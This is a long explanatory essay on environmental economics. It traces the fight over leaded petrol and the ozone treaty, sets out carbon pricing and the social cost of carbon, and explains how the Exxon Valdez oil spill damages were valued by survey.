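Manufactured doubt is the deliberate use of gaps in the evidence to delay regulation, and it doesn't require false results. If nobody funds a study of children, a company can truthfully tell a hearing that no study has found harm to children. Ethyl had the right to review the government's early animal experiments before publication. Rival refiners could not easily warn drivers through advertising, either. According to *Timeline*, a chronology of leaded petrol, the Federal Trade Commission ordered one in 1936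 to stop disparaging Ethyl's product after it advertised that its own petrol needed "no dangerous chemicals".

The geochemist Clair Patterson came to the subject by accident, when lead from his surroundings kept contaminating the meteorite samples he was using to estimate the age of the Earth. In 1965 he published evidence that modern lead levels were far above natural ones. He and his colleagues eventually estimated that people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. He used Greenland ice and ancient mummies as the uncontaminated comparison that Kehoe's studies lacked.

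Kehoe reviewed the 1965 article and recommended publishing it so that it could be "faced and demolished". Patterson said visitors from Ethyl offered him research money in return for favourable results. After he refused, the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute ended his contracts. Trustees of the California Institute of Technology also pressed for his dismissal, but he kept his job.

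### Needleman's study of children's teeth

Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, wanted to know whether lead harmed children who had no symptoms. A blood test shows recent exposure, but lead stays in teeth for years, and children start losing their baby teeth at about six. According to The Pump Handle, a public health website, his team recruited first and second graders in Chelsea and Somerville, Massachusetts, between 1975 and 1978. Teachers collected the children's baby teeth and answered 11 questions about each child, such as whether the child was easily distracted.

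Needleman and his colleagues chose 58 children with high lead levels in their teeth and 100 with low levels, and tested their intelligence, language, attention and reaction time. Parents took a vocabulary test and gave a medical and social history. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* (1979) reported that the high-lead children scored about 5 points lower on the IQ test and did worse on attention and several language measures. None of 39 other variables explained the differences. Teachers had rated all 2,146 children whose teeth the team analysed, and problem behaviour was more common among children with higher lead levels.

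The psychologist Claire Ernhart and other critics questioned how Needleman's team had selected the children and analysed the results. In 1991 the National Institutes of Health requested an inquiry. Kovarik traces the request to a suggestion from a law firm representing Ethyl. Needleman sued the institutes and his own university. In 1994 federal investigators cleared him of misconduct but found that he had misrepresented details of his methods and misplotted some graphs, as Sklaroff (1994) reported in *Health Column*. They told him to publish corrections.

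EPA had meanwhile re-examined the data. In Newsweek's *lead lies and data tape*, Hugh Pitcher, who worked on the data at the agency, defended leaving out children for reasons such as a head injury. He said the team had chosen which children to exclude before learning their IQs. The article concluded that any lapses had not changed the result. By then EPA had stopped relying on the study, because newer research had found effects at lower levels of lead.

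This kind of research was still open to a reasonable objection, because poorer children often have more lead in their blood and poverty can lower test scores for other reasons. Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, argued that the analysis of seven groups had not controlled well enough for such influences and had favoured the lead measurement most strongly associated with IQ. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that they had agreed on this rule in advance. That stopped them from choosing a rule to suit the results, but selecting the strongest association can still exaggerate the effect.

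Better evidence that poverty does not explain the lower IQs comes from New Zealand, where lead affected children of all social classes (Bichell, 2017). Researchers there still found that IQ fell by about 1.5 points for every 5 micrograms of lead.

### How the United States removed the lead

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut three pollutants other than lead by 90%. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, planned to meet this requirement with a catalytic converter, a device that cleans exhaust gas. Lead ruins the platinum in the converter, so most new cars from the 1975 model year onwards needed unleaded petrol. Carmakers now had a commercial reason to oppose lead, but only because the law had made them cut other pollutants.

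Ethyl tried and failed to promote a converter that could tolerate lead. If it had succeeded, new cars might have continued to burn leaded petrol, so EPA wanted a separate rule based on health, which would also reduce the lead from older cars. Needleman later recalled a DuPont employee explaining over dinner why the company hadn't developed a safer additive. The employee said DuPont's economists expected petrol sales to level off, so $100 million of research would not pay for itself.

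The EPA was in a much stronger position than the Surgeon General of 1925. It had legal authority over fuels, and the government was beginning to fund research outside the industry's control. Scientists could measure lead in blood and street dust, and refiners could raise the quality of petrol without adding lead, at modest cost.

Even so, the health rule nearly failed. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall drafting the rule as new EPA employees while drivers queued for petrol during the 1973 oil embargo. The federal health department said there was no firm evidence that lead from petrol harmed the general public. Some of this doubt was sincere. Lead paint caused the worst poisonings, and doctors feared that a campaign against leaded petrol would draw attention and money away from the paint problem.

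In December 1973, EPA issued a rule requiring refiners to cut the average lead content of petrol from about 2.2 grams a gallon to 0.5 by 1979. Ethyl sued, and a three-judge panel set the rule aside, but the full appeals court restored it in 1976. The court held that EPA could act to prevent harm without proving that harm had already occurred, which was close to what the health experts had asked for in 1925.

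Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in petrol fell by 50%, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. This was strong evidence against the industry's claim that airborne lead hardly mattered. In 1981 a White House task force proposed relaxing the limits anyway, but the administration changed its mind the next year.

EPA then considered removing nearly all the remaining lead. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) estimated that this would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986 and bring benefits of about $7.8 billion. Lower blood pressure in adults accounted for $5.9 billion. Research on that effect was new, but even with that $5.9 billion excluded, the benefits were about three times the cost. Nearly half of the remaining $1.9 billion came from lower spending on car maintenance, because lead corroded engines and exhausts. The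 estimate for children, about $600 million, included the cost of medical care and extra teaching but not the value of lost intelligence itself.

EPA lowered the limit on lead in petrol from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.5 in July 1985 and to 0.1 in January 1986. The average American child's blood lead fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991. Manufacturers also took lead out of food cans and household paint during those years, but Bridbord and Hanson attribute most of the decline to petrol.

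### From Europe to Algeria

Converters also helped end leaded petrol in Europe. Germany had limited lead since 1972, while Britain, home to Europe's largest producer of lead additives, moved more slowly. In 1983, after a well-funded public campaign, the British government asked the European Commission to allow a switch to lead-free fuel. The Commission was unenthusiastic until Germany, worried about dying forests, decided it needed converters to reduce other exhaust gases. Germany then cut taxes on unleaded petrol until it was cheaper than leaded.

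Ethyl's overseas business grew tenfold between 1964 and 1981. In 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme began a campaign against leaded petrol, nearly every country in sub-Saharan Africa still used it. By 2006 they had all banned it, according to Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline*.

The last few countries took much longer to stop using leaded petrol. Michigan Public's *The World Has Finally Stopped Using Leaded Gasoline* attributes the delay to wars and to chemical companies bribing officials to buy large stockpiles. One producer, Innospec, paid $40 million in 2010 to settle a case that included bribery in Indonesia and Iraq. Some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

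### Estimates of the total harm

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to lead exposure, an average of about 2.6 each. They estimated exposure before 1976 from records of petrol consumption, because national blood surveys began only that year. The total also depends on how much of the link between lead and IQ is causal, but it would still exceed 400 million points if confounding accounted for half of the link.

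Hatfield and Tsai estimated in 2011 that leaded fuel caused 1.1 million deaths, 60 million crimes and the loss of 322 million IQ points worldwide each year, at a cost of $2.4 trillion. The crime figure is the least reliable, because much of the evidence compares national trends in lead and crime over decades when many other things changed.

Estimates of current deaths vary even more. *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults* (Larsen and Sánchez-Triana, 2023) attributed 5.5 million deaths from cardiovascular disease in 2019 to lead, with a range of 2.3 to 8.3 million. The Global Burden of Disease project had estimated about 900,000 deaths from lead that year. Both figures include lead from sources other than petrol, such as old paint and battery recycling.

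## The ozone layer and the climate

A country could reduce lead pollution in its own streets by banning leaded petrol, whatever its neighbours did. No country can protect the ozone layer or the climate alone, because the gases that damage them spread around the planet. Governments nevertheless agreed to protect the ozone layer 13 years after the first clear scientific warning, but emitters pay nothing for most greenhouse gas emissions.

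### The warning and the treaty

Thomas Midgley, the chemist who had put lead in petrol, also led the development of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the late 1920s. They replaced the toxic and flammable gases then used in refrigerators. CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe in a kitchen, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam.

In *Stratospheric Sink for Chlorofluoromethanes* (1974), the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) drift up to the stratosphere because nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom removes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a loose oxygen atom and can then react again, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes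 skin cancer and cataracts. Molina and Rowland also estimated that CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, so the damage would continue long after production stopped.

Some consumers stopped buying spray cans containing CFCs before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a fact sheet from an advocacy group, traces the end of CFCs to these boycotts. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses of the gases kept growing.

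In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station each October had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted such a large loss. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the loss. The treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and gave poorer countries ten more years. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 required a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries, and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. Every country has now ratified the treaty.

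### Why countries joined

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), attributes the treaty's success to the incentives governments faced. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, so governments had few factories to regulate. Substitutes also cost little compared with the harm CFCs caused.

Barrett cites a 1988 EPA analysis, which estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion. If other countries complied too, Americans would gain about $3.6 trillion, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. If the United States acted alone, Americans would still gain about $1.4 trillion, more than sixty times the cost. These totals cover more than a century and depend on uncertain projections, but even a very large error would not have changed the conclusion that the benefits exceeded the cost.

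Smaller countries had less reason to act, since they could benefit from the ozone layer's recovery without giving up CFCs, and producers could have moved there. The treaty therefore banned members from trading CFCs with non-members and from importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

Suppose 100 similar countries are deciding whether to join. Cutting CFCs costs each country 8 more than it gains from its own cut, and trade in the restricted goods with any one other country is worth 0.2. If 50 others have joined, a country that stays out loses 10 in trade with them. Joining would cost it 17.8, which is the 8 plus 9.8 in lost trade with the 49 outsiders, so it stays out. If 70 others have joined, staying out costs 14 and joining costs 13.8, so it joins. If all 99 others have joined, staying out costs 19.8 and joining costs only 8.

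A trade ban of this kind works only if enough countries join at the start. The Montreal Protocol therefore took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it.

The affordable substitutes were partly a result of regulation, so a government that had waited for them before regulating might have waited a long time. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, and expanded it again in 1986. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much of the credit to the treaty's expert panels, in which engineers from industry kept finding cheaper ways to do without CFCs. Electronics companies, for instance, had used CFCs to clean circuit boards, and found that they could use water-based cleaners or a different way of soldering instead.

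### Recovery so far

The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The gases already in the air take decades to disappear. According to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN weather agency WMO, the amount in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole appeared. The UN's 2022 assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

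The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) gives two ranks for the 2025 hole, fourth and fifth weakest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area in 48 years of monitoring. The American weather agency, NOAA (2026), attributes the size of the 2026 hole to an unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of wind that traps very cold air over Antarctica. That hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine were still at their 2000 levels.

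The treaty has a gap that may delay the recovery. It exempts gases that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed very little would escape. Reimann (2026) estimates that about 3.6% of production escapes, compared with 0.5% in the reference case. If leaks continue at this rate, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will recover about seven years late (range 6 to 11). Feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, partly to make the gases that replaced CFCs, according to *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected* in Eos. IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations, recorded that governments put off a decision on feedstocks at their November 2025 meeting.

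Enforcement depends on air measurements as well as national reports. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. Most of the world has no stations close enough to trace emissions this way. At their November 2026 meeting, governments discussed building more stations but could not agree on how to run them.

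### Why the climate is harder

Greenhouse gases meet few of Barrett's conditions. Nearly every household and firm emits them, and fossil fuels supply about four fifths of the world's energy. Ending these emissions would require replacing power stations, which was not necessary to stop using CFCs in 1987.

A country that cuts its emissions gets only part of the benefit. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $185 of damage worldwide and one country suffers 10% of it, that country gains $18.50 by preventing the emission. It has no selfish reason to spend more than that, although the world would gain from spending up to $185.

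The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did little to change these incentives. It set limits for rich countries but had no trade penalty for staying out. The United States never ratified it. A country that missed its target was supposed to make deeper cuts in the next period, but it could avoid them by leaving, as Canada did in 2011. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target.

The ozone treaty may have done more for the climate than Kyoto, because CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Guus Velders and colleagues estimated in 2007 that by 2010 the phase-out would have reduced warming emissions by five to six times as much as Kyoto's target. Many of the first replacements for CFCs, the hydrofluorocarbons, were also strong greenhouse gases. Governments agreed to cut them in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. This should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the 2022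 assessment cited in the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

### The social cost of carbon

A Pigouvian tax on carbon dioxide would equal the social cost of carbon, which is the estimated monetary damage from emitting one more tonne. Economists calculate it by running a model of the world twice, the second time with a little more carbon dioxide in one year. The model projects population, income and emissions, calculates how much the extra gas warms each later year, and converts that warming into damage such as lost crops and early deaths. Economists then discount each year's extra damage, reducing it more the further off it is, and add up the results.

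In *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, Kevin Rennert, Frank Errickson and colleagues (2022) estimated that social cost at an average of $185 a tonne in 2020 dollars. They ran their model to 2300 thousands of times, each time drawing different values for growth, emissions and the climate's response, and 90% of the results fell between $44 and $413. Deaths from heat and other temperature changes account for $90 of the $185, farming for $84, energy use in buildings for $9 and rising seas for $2.

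The estimate leaves out much of what people fear from climate change, including the loss of species, wars, and most of the harm from abrupt shifts in the climate. It is therefore an incomplete objective itself, and a carbon tax of $185 would not cover the harms it omits. Critics have also argued that the estimate is too high. The economist Ross McKitrick argued in 2025 that a fuller version of the crop data shows little or no loss of yields, because extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow. If farming losses were zero, the estimate would drop to about $101.

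The choice of discount rate matters even more than the farming estimate. This table shows what $100 of damage a century from now is worth today at a constant rate, beside the average that Rennert and colleagues got from the same model by changing only the near-term discount rate:

| Discount rate | Value today of $100 of damage in 100 years | Social cost of carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $5.20 | $80 |
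| 2.5% | $8.46 | $118 |
| 2% | $13.80 | $185 |
| 1.5% | $22.56 | $308 |

Halving the discount rate from 3% to 1.5% nearly quadruples the social cost of carbon, even though the projected floods, deaths and failed harvests are the same.

Economists often calculate the discount rate as *r* = *ρ* + *ηg*, where *ρ* is how much less people's welfare counts merely because they live later, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year, people a century from now will be about seven times as rich as people today, so losing a dollar should hurt them less.

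The economist Nicholas Stern, in his 2006 review for the British government, set *ρ* at 0.1%, *η* at 1 and *g* at 1.3%, which gives a rate of 1.4%. He thought the only good reason to give future people less weight was the small chance that they would never exist. William Nordhaus, who built one of the first models of this kind, used 1.5% for *ρ* and 2 for *η*. With growth of 2%, this gives 5.5%, close to what investments earned. $100 of damage a century from now is worth about $25 today at Stern's rate and 47 cents at Nordhaus's.

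Nordhaus could argue that if other investments earn 5.5%, making those investments and leaving the proceeds to people in 2100 would make them better off. This is a good argument if somebody actually invests the money for them, but if people today spend it, the future victims get nothing and Stern's approach looks more reasonable. Safe government bonds have also paid far less than 5.5% for decades, which is one reason Rennert and colleagues chose 2%.

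### A much higher estimate

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024), by Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig, puts the social cost of carbon at $1,056 a tonne, and later versions put it above $1,200. Earlier researchers had mostly tested whether a country's economy did worse than others in a year when its own weather was unusually hot. That method misses any harm that affects all countries at once.

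Bilal and Känzig used global temperature instead. Volcanic eruptions, the Pacific warming known as El Niño and other natural causes push it above or below its trend. They identified these unexpected changes and tracked economic output in 173 countries over the next ten years. An unexpected rise of 1°C was followed by a fall in world output that reached 12% after six years, about six times the damage in earlier work. Their explanation is that a warm planet, and especially a warm ocean, brings more extreme heat, drought and storms than a hot year in a single country does. They then used the estimated damage in a standard model of economic growth to calculate the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide.

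Bilal and Känzig have far less data than the number of countries suggests, because there is only one global temperature a year and their main sample covers about 60 years. Some of the warmest surprises happened around the time of oil crises or recessions. They control for oil prices and earlier economic conditions, but it is hard to rule out coincidence with so few events. The natural surprises were also at most a few tenths of a degree and lasted a few years. A permanent rise of 1°C might do less damage per degree, because people would have time to adapt, or more, because ice sheets would have time to melt.

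In December 2025 *Nature* retracted another estimate based on national output, a widely cited study by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, after critics showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan had greatly increased its projected losses. Bilal and Känzig used a different method, so the retraction doesn't count directly against their result, but it is a reason to wait for other researchers to test it.

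If they are even roughly right, the climate resembles the ozone layer more than most economists had thought, because the United States would gain from cutting its emissions even if no other country did, as it did from cutting CFCs. In the first version of their paper, they estimated that each tonne of emissions does $211 of damage to the United States alone, compared with a cost of about $80 a tonne for the measures in the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022.

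### What emitters actually pay

The World Bank's *Carbon pricing raises over $107 billion in government revenue* (2026) counts 87 carbon pricing policies, which cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The average price is nearly $21 a tonne, and the policies raised more than $107 billion in 2025.

The $21 average leaves out emissions that have no price. Climate Focus' *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2025* (2025), describing the previous edition of the Bank's report, calls it the average "for implemented instruments". The regional figures also support this reading. If the $21 counted the 71% of emissions without a price as zero, priced emissions would have to average about $72. But even Europe and Central Asia, the region with the highest average price, averages only $68, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*.

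A price of $21 a tonne on 29% of emissions averages about $6 a tonne across all emissions. That is about 3% of Rennert's $185 and 0.6% of the $1,056 that Bilal and Känzig first estimated. It is about 6% of the $103 median that Ritchie and Rosado (2026) cite in *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?*, which comes from some 11,500 published estimates in a database by the economist Richard Tol.

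Governments collect less than $6, because they give away many of the permits. The world emits roughly 55 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, so $107 billion is about $2 a tonne. A free permit can still discourage pollution, as the American sulphur permits did.

Ritchie and Rosado find that less than 10% of carbon dioxide emissions are priced above $10 a tonne, and less than 0.5% above $100. A price of $10 a tonne adds about 2% to the cost of petrol, which drivers would hardly notice among the usual price changes.

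These figures count only direct carbon prices. Britain's fuel duty is not officially a carbon tax, but at more than 50 pence a litre it amounts to over £200 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Many governments also subsidize fossil fuels, which has the opposite effect.

### What the prices have done to emissions

Low carbon prices have still reduced emissions. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt et al., 2024) combined 80 evaluations of 21 schemes. Each evaluation compared actual emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without the price. At least 17 of the schemes had cut emissions, by 5% to 21%. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and correcting for this lowered the range to 4% to 15%.

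The schemes in force today together cover 29% of world emissions. If each reduced the emissions it covers by that much, world emissions would be only about 1% to 4% lower. Carbon pricing has worked roughly as Pigou would have expected, but on a small scale and at low prices.

The effect also depends on whether emitters have an alternative. In 2013 Britain added a tax on top of the European permit price for fuel burned in power stations. Marion Leroutier (2022), in *Carbon pricing and power sector decarbonization*, estimated that between 2013 and 2017 the tax kept the sector's annual emissions 20% to 26% lower, on average, than they would otherwise have been. Britain already had gas-fired stations with spare capacity, so a moderate tax was enough to make gas cheaper than coal. Drivers have fewer options in the short run. Julius Andersson (2019) found that Sweden's carbon tax and the extension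 of value-added tax to fuel together cut transport emissions by about 11%, even though the carbon tax is among the highest in the world.

### Reversals and expansions

Australia introduced a carbon price of A$23 a tonne in July 2012. Tony Abbott won the 2013 election promising to "axe the tax", and Parliament repealed it in July 2014. Emissions from electricity fell while the price applied and rose after the repeal. Part of that swing came from hydroelectric companies, which had saved up water and used it to generate extra power while coal was expensive.

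From 2019 Canada's federal government charged for the carbon in petrol and heating fuel. To protect this carbon price, it returned about 90% of the revenue to households. The charge reached C$80 a tonne in 2024. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues (2022) found that many Canadians underestimated their rebate or did not know they received one, and that telling them the true amount did little to increase support. Drivers saw the charge every time they filled up. In 2025 the new prime minister, Mark Carney, set the fuel charge to zero from 1 April but kept the carbon price for large industrial emitters. World revenue from carbon taxes fell by 20% that year, largely because of this decision, according to H2 Bulletin.

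The United States has never had a federal carbon price, although California and several other states have their own. It relied on regulations and subsidies instead, and has since reversed many of them. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for its limits on emissions from cars. A 2025 law had already cut short the tax credits for wind and solar power, which now go only to projects that started construction by 4 July 2026 or begin operating by the end of 2027.

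Carbon pricing has grown overall despite these reversals. In 2010 it covered only 7% of carbon dioxide emissions, according to Ritchie and Rosado. China opened a national permit market for power stations in 2021 and extended it to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. Twidale (2026) reports new schemes in India, Japan, Viet Nam, Mauritania and Serbia. Japan's scheme covers more than 700 companies and over half of the country's emissions, according to *Carbon Pricing Covers 29% of Global Emissions and Hits Record $107 Billion*.

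Some of the new schemes are weaker than their coverage suggests. China gives a power station permits in proportion to the electricity it produces. Suppose the standard is 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a coal plant emits 0.9. At $10 a tonne, the plant pays $1 per megawatt-hour for the 0.1 tonnes above the standard, instead of $9 for everything it emits. The scheme rewards cleaner coal plants but barely encourages anyone to replace coal, and it sets no fixed limit on total emissions. India's scheme also sets targets per unit of output. China plans to introduce absolute limits in some industries from 2027.

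### Subsidies and cheap technology

Many people who study climate policy think subsidies for clean technology have achieved more than carbon prices. From 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity, which created a large market when panels were still very expensive. Manufacturers, increasingly in China and with help from the Chinese government, learned to make them more cheaply. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number produced, so ten doublings reduce it to about a tenth.

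This progress is a positive externality. German electricity customers paid for much of the early learning, and buyers in India and Kenya now benefit from it. Economists would therefore recommend a subsidy even if carbon already had the right price. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, found that the best policy in their model uses both a carbon tax and a subsidy for clean research, and that a carbon tax alone would have to be much higher.

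Cheap technology also removes much of the problem that Barrett identified. If solar power costs less than coal power, a country gains by switching whether or not other countries do, so it needs no treaty to make it switch. A later government can repeal a tax or a tax credit, but the rest of the world will still know how to build cheap panels.

But a subsidy discourages energy use less than a tax does. Suppose coal power costs $50 per megawatt-hour and emits one tonne of carbon dioxide, while solar power costs $60. A tax of $15 a tonne raises the cost of coal power to $65, so buyers switch to solar and pay $60. A subsidy of $15 for solar also makes them switch, but they pay $45 instead of the original $50, so they will probably use more electricity. If some of that extra demand comes at night, coal plants may supply it. A subsidy for solar panels also does little to reduce emissions from making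 steel or cement, where the clean methods still cost more.

The evidence from actual policies favours using several together. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Annika Stechemesser and colleagues (2024) examined about 1,500 policies in 41 countries between 1998 and 2022. They found 63 sudden drops in emissions that economic growth, population and other ordinary influences could not explain. Most followed a combination of policies, and subsidies and regulations usually worked better when a government also raised the price of pollution. However, the method would miss a policy that worked slowly. The benefits of Germany's solar subsidies, for example, took more than a decade to arrive and came largely in other countries.

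## Putting a price on the Exxon Valdez oil spill

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Fishermen could claim for their lost catch at market prices. Alaska and the federal government also wanted damages on behalf of the public, but most Americans had never been to the Sound and never would. Setting those damages required an estimate of what these people had lost and how much money would make up for it.

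Economists call the benefit of fishing, boating or walking in a place its use value. Passive-use value is what the place is worth to people who never go there. Resources for the Future's *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill* traces it to a sense of stewardship or a wish to leave wild places for later generations. Passive-use value is an extreme case of a public good, since nobody can charge people for being glad that a place exists.

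Federal rules had treated surveys, the only way to measure passive-use value, as the least reliable way to assess damage. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) recounts that an appeals court rejected that ranking later in 1989 and held that governments could recover passive-use losses. If Alaska could show that the whole American public had lost something, Exxon might owe billions.

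### Values that show up in behaviour

For many unpriced goods, economists can infer a value from what people pay for something related. If a house beside a busy road sells for £20,000 less than an otherwise identical house on a quiet street, buyers are paying £20,000 to avoid the noise and fumes. This assumes that buyers know about the pollution and that the economist has allowed for every other difference, such as the local schools.

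Another method estimates a place's value from what people spend to get there. Suppose a beach is free, but nearby households spend $10 on fuel and time for each trip and go five times a year. Households further away make one fewer trip a year for every extra $10 a trip costs, so those who spend $50 go once. This suggests that a nearby household would have paid $50 for its first trip, $40 for its second and so on, down to $10 for its fifth. It pays only $10 each time, so the beach is worth $100 a year to it beyond the cost of getting there. If an oil spill closes the beach for a year, the household loses that $100. The calculation assumes that near and distant households like beaches equally, which is doubtful if beach lovers move to the coast.

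Wages can show how much people will pay for safety. Suppose workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of dying each year for $1,000 more in pay. Ten thousand of these workers together receive an extra $10 million a year, and on average one more of them dies. Economists say these workers value a statistical life at $10 million. The arithmetic is the same if 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, because together they spend $10 million to prevent one expected death.

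The $10 million is a way of adding up small risks, and few people would accept certain death for that sum. The figure depends on workers knowing the risks and having safer jobs to choose from. A worker with no other offer may take a dangerous job for no extra pay, which would put the value of that worker's life at zero. Poorer people also tend to accept less money. If they take the same risk for $300, the method gives $3 million, so governments usually apply one figure to everybody in the country. Most of the benefits that EPA has claimed for clean air come from multiplying the number of deaths prevented by a figure like this.

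### The Alaska survey

None of these methods can detect passive-use value, because someone in Ohio who is upset about dead seabirds in Alaska may not spend or do anything differently. Alaska therefore paid for a contingent valuation survey, in which researchers describe a change in an unpriced good and ask people what they would pay for it. The method is called contingent because the answers depend on the situation described.

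Carson and colleagues spent 18 months developing the questionnaire, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a random sample of homes across the United States and completed 1,043 interviews, a response rate of 75%. Each interview lasted about 40 minutes, and interviewers spent nearly half of that time explaining the spill and a plan to prevent another. Under the plan, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years, until all tankers had double hulls.

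The team tried to avoid inflating the answers. Interviewers showed no photographs of oiled birds. They explained that the spill had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds but threatened no species with extinction, and that bird numbers should recover within three to five years. They also read out reasons for opposing the plan, such as having better uses for the money. They then asked people how they would vote if the plan cost their household a one-time tax, which they set at one of four levels:

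| Tax per household | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| $30 | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| $60 | 51% | 44% | 6% |
| $120 | 34% | 59% | 7% |

Interviewers then asked supporters about a higher tax and opponents about a lower one. The team counted "not sure" as a vote against and estimated from all the answers that the median household would pay about $30. Multiplying this by the roughly 90 million English-speaking households gave $2.8 billion.

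Using the median instead of the mean made the estimate much lower. Suppose three households would pay $0, $30 and $210. The median is $30, which suggests a total of $90, but together they would pay $240. The survey answers were lopsided in the same way, and a later estimate based on the mean came to $7.19 billion. Asking what people would pay also tends to give a lower figure than asking what compensation they would accept. Compensation is the right measure in principle, since the public had already suffered the loss, but people tend to exaggerate how much they would need.

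Exxon spent more than $2 billion on cleaning up and restoring the coast, and settled with the two governments for another $1 billion. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation: A Practical Alternative when Prices Aren't Available*, notes that Exxon saw the survey results before it settled and that the total was close to the survey's estimate. The match is weak evidence that the estimate was right, because much of the $2 billion was for the cleanup and both sides had other reasons to avoid a trial. Carson's comparison with use value is more informative, since another group of economists had put the lost recreation in the Sound at only $4 million.

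The Coast Guard later introduced an escort system much like the one in the survey. Shippers had stopped using escort tugs before the spill because they seemed expensive and unnecessary. Soon after the tugs returned, one pushed a tanker away when it was about 100 feet from the rocks.

### The bird study

Exxon hired its own researchers to test whether such surveys could be trusted. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues collected 1,205 questionnaires from shoppers at two malls in Georgia, asking what they would pay to cover oil-filled ponds with nets to save migrating waterfowl. They randomly assigned each shopper to a version in which the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

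On average, people were willing to pay as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. If these amounts measured the value of the birds, each bird would be worth 100 times as much when 2,000 were saved as when 200,000 were. Critics concluded that people were paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had found something similar in 1986, when people offered only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one region.

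The questionnaire may have caused part of the problem. It described 2,000 birds as much less than 1% of the population and 200,000 as about 2%, so some shoppers may have thought both losses were trivial. It took 10 to 12 minutes and asked people to name an amount instead of voting on one. The researchers discarded 29% of the responses. Random assignment made the three groups comparable, so using shoppers is a less serious flaw than it seems.

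Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?*, proposed a stricter test. Suppose one group would pay $50 to clean up a lake, and a second group, told that this lake was already clean, would pay $40 to clean up another. A third group should offer about $90 for both. If it offers $55, the answers are inconsistent. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed such a test, and they concluded that contingent valuation was unsuitable for assessing damages or for cost-benefit analysis.

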